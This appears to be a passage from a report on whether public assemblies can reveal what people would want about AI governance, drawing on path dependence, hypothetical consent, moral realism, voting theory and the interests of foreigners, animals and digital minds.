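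Pólya's urn, a standard example from probability theory, illustrates how views can settle even when nothing fixes in advance where they will end up. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. After many draws the share of red balls barely changes, but it could have settled anywhere between 0% and 100%, with every share equally likely. Suppose red balls are arguments for freedom, blue balls are arguments for community, and each argument that persuades the nurse makes her more open to the next one of its kind. After ten years of reading she would have firm values and good reasons for them, but an identical nurse who had read a different book first might have equally firm values that oppose hers.

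Asking the nurse again a year later would not reveal this, but holding other assemblies with different briefings might. Yudkowsky responds to path dependence by proposing that where humanity's course is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. That is sensible, but if most questions about the good society are path-dependent, like the urn, the AI would have very little to act on.

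*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle about a simulated grid. With enough education the hunter might come to share this interest, but it is hard to believe he had wanted to solve the puzzle all along. People may also refuse to follow their wiser selves. In an example from Forethought, someone buying his partner a birthday present suspects that after countless years of moral reflection he would no longer see why his partner matters more than a stranger. He may well buy the present anyway, and few people would call that a mistake.

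### Agreement that nobody gave

Even if organisers knew what an informed public would choose, they couldn't say that the public had agreed to it. Dworkin made this objection, that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", to Rawls's argument that people behind a veil of ignorance would accept his principles.

He imagines two people playing poker who discover, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is one card short. One wants to throw in the hand, and the other refuses because he is about to win. Telling the second player that he would have agreed before the game to throw in such hands only draws attention to the fairness of that rule, which is the real argument. In another example, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but discovered on Tuesday that it was valuable, and no court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

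The painting example is a stronger objection to the veil of ignorance than to extrapolated volition. People behind the veil choose in ignorance, much as the owner would have on Monday, whereas Yudkowsky would consult the informed owner. But the poker example counts against both. Suppose one of the 30 is ill and wants AI to run health policy because she thinks it would find a cure sooner. If somebody tells her that she would accept human rule after long reflection, she can ask what reasons would persuade her. Organisers should give her those reasons now if they are good, and her imagined agreement does not make up for bad ones.

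Dworkin accepts hypothetical consent as an exception when a person already leans toward agreeing and can't be asked. For example, a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may give him a transfusion if there is every reason to think he would agree. Most citizens can be asked, so guessing at their consent is a poor substitute for asking. Hypothetical agreement doesn't give them a say, but it can still help a government avoid rules that clash with what they care about.

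### Finding values or making them

So far, this report has treated values as something an assembly discovers. The political theorist Benjamin Barber argues instead, in *Strong Democracy* (1984), that politics begins where no independent standard can settle a question, and that citizens create common purposes by talking and acting together. On this view, the 100 members created their shared commitment to human rule rather than discovering it, much as a couple who plan a life together create aims that neither had before.

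If Barber is right, the question of what an informed public would want may have no answer until the public has deliberated. Assemblies could also reach different results without any of them being wrong, since two towns can build different ways of life. Asking members again after a year still makes sense, because views that disappear within months can hardly be called commitments. But using a machine to calculate the outcome in advance would defeat the purpose of deliberation, as would a government imposing one group's new values on millions of people who had no part in forming them.

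Moral realists think some answers to moral questions are correct whatever anyone concludes, so they will say that people can make a bad commitment together. If digital minds could suffer and an assembly agreed that they should be slaves, its members would have done something wrong, however sincere and lasting their agreement. Realists can also point to how people argue. When the farmer tells the nurse that work matters, he is telling her that she has overlooked something, not inviting her to make it true.

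Realists can also challenge anyone who trusts informed views more than uninformed ones. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch points out that good conditions matter for reading a watch because there is a correct time to read. He asks why people's informed attitudes should count for more than their present ones if attitudes create value. One reply is that information helps people get what they already care about, as it would help Fred get his diamond. That explains why information matters when people are mistaken about means, but not which of two conflicting values someone should keep.

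Realism does not give the vote much authority, though. Condorcet's jury theorem shows when a majority is a good guide to the truth. If 101 people judge independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time when each person has a 55% chance of being right, but only about 16% of the time when each has a 45% chance. Nobody knows which chance is closer to the real one for questions about 2080, and people who grew up in the same century don't judge independently.

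Agreement across countries would be only slightly better evidence. Forethought suggests that liberal values may have spread because of which countries industrialised first or won wars, because they suit a post-industrial economy, or because trade rewards conformity. None of these causes would make people likely to be right about a society where human labour has no economic value. Forethought also expects the correct moral view, if there is one, to strike most people as strange and even alien, so an assembly that considered it might well reject it.

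### People and animals outside the room

Any claim about what would be good has to take into account people who had no vote. People in other countries are the easiest to include, because organisers can ask them. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, but a decision there to let AI govern, or to create digital minds in large numbers, could affect everyone else. An American assembly can reasonably decide how Americans are governed, but on matters that cross borders it needs foreign members or parallel assemblies abroad before anyone describes its result as what humanity wants.

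Future people will get their turn as long as the assembly makes its rules easy to repeal.

Animals can't take part in the deliberation. Scientists can measure some of what they want, for instance by how hard a hen will push against a weighted door to reach a nest, but a hen can't object to a constitution. Forethought notes that people who suffered discrimination won much of their progress by persuading, protesting and striking, which the roughly 200 million chickens that humans slaughter each day cannot do. If the assembly votes to keep all major decisions with humans, humans will also keep deciding how chickens are treated. An AI government might treat them better or worse, and the assembly should at least hear from someone who has thought about which is more likely.

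Digital minds raise a different problem, because they might be able to say whether they are content. Forethought warns that designers could make them never complain and even enjoy a kind of servitude that might still be bad. Such a mind's answer would reveal only what its designers wanted it to say. Organisers could instead ask members which designs they would forbid even if the resulting minds approved. Some members will think that a mind cannot be wronged by a life it enjoys, and the report should record their disagreement with the others along with the vote.

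### Whether a result should bind anyone

The case against making the results binding is that people today could be badly wrong and make their mistake permanent. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* reports his argument that people this century will be able to predictably influence the value of the far future. The assembly also has no authority of its own, since the public hasn't consented, so a legislature or a referendum would have to turn its result into law.

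The case for making the results binding is that somebody will make these decisions anyway. Frazier notes that no formal democratic oversight shaped the constitution of Anthropic's model Claude or the equivalent documents at other leading companies, and that a small number of private actors hold the power to write them. If governments set aside the assembly's vote because it might not reflect lasting values, these documents will still take effect, although nobody has shown that they would pass the same tests.

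Frazier's proposed council is a better model for binding decisions about AI than a permanent constitutional rule, because its decisions could be revised. Each new council could keep, amend or replace the constitutions that the previous one chose. A government centre that evaluates AI could also reconvene the council early if AI advanced so much that a constitution became inadequate.

The most defensible law to follow from the vote on human rule would bar giving any AI system powers that people cannot withdraw, and would expire after ten years unless voters renewed it. This is less than the 70 wanted, and some of the 30 might support it too. A country can lift such a ban later, but it may never recover powers it has given away. Delay also carries risks, since the ill woman may die before the ten years are up and a rival country may gain an irreversible lead.

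An expiry date also protects people less than it seems to. In the invented results, 40 people in 100 want human rule from either starting point, 30 want AI rule from either, and 30 support whichever is already in place. If human rule comes first, voters renew it by 70 to 30, but if AI rule comes first, the same voters renew it by 60 to 40. Either arrangement could last for generations because it came first. Organisers of a renewal vote should have a new assembly consider the question from both starting points and publish both answers. It would help even more if some regions had tried AI government in the meantime, with powers they could take back, so that voters could compare the two in practice.
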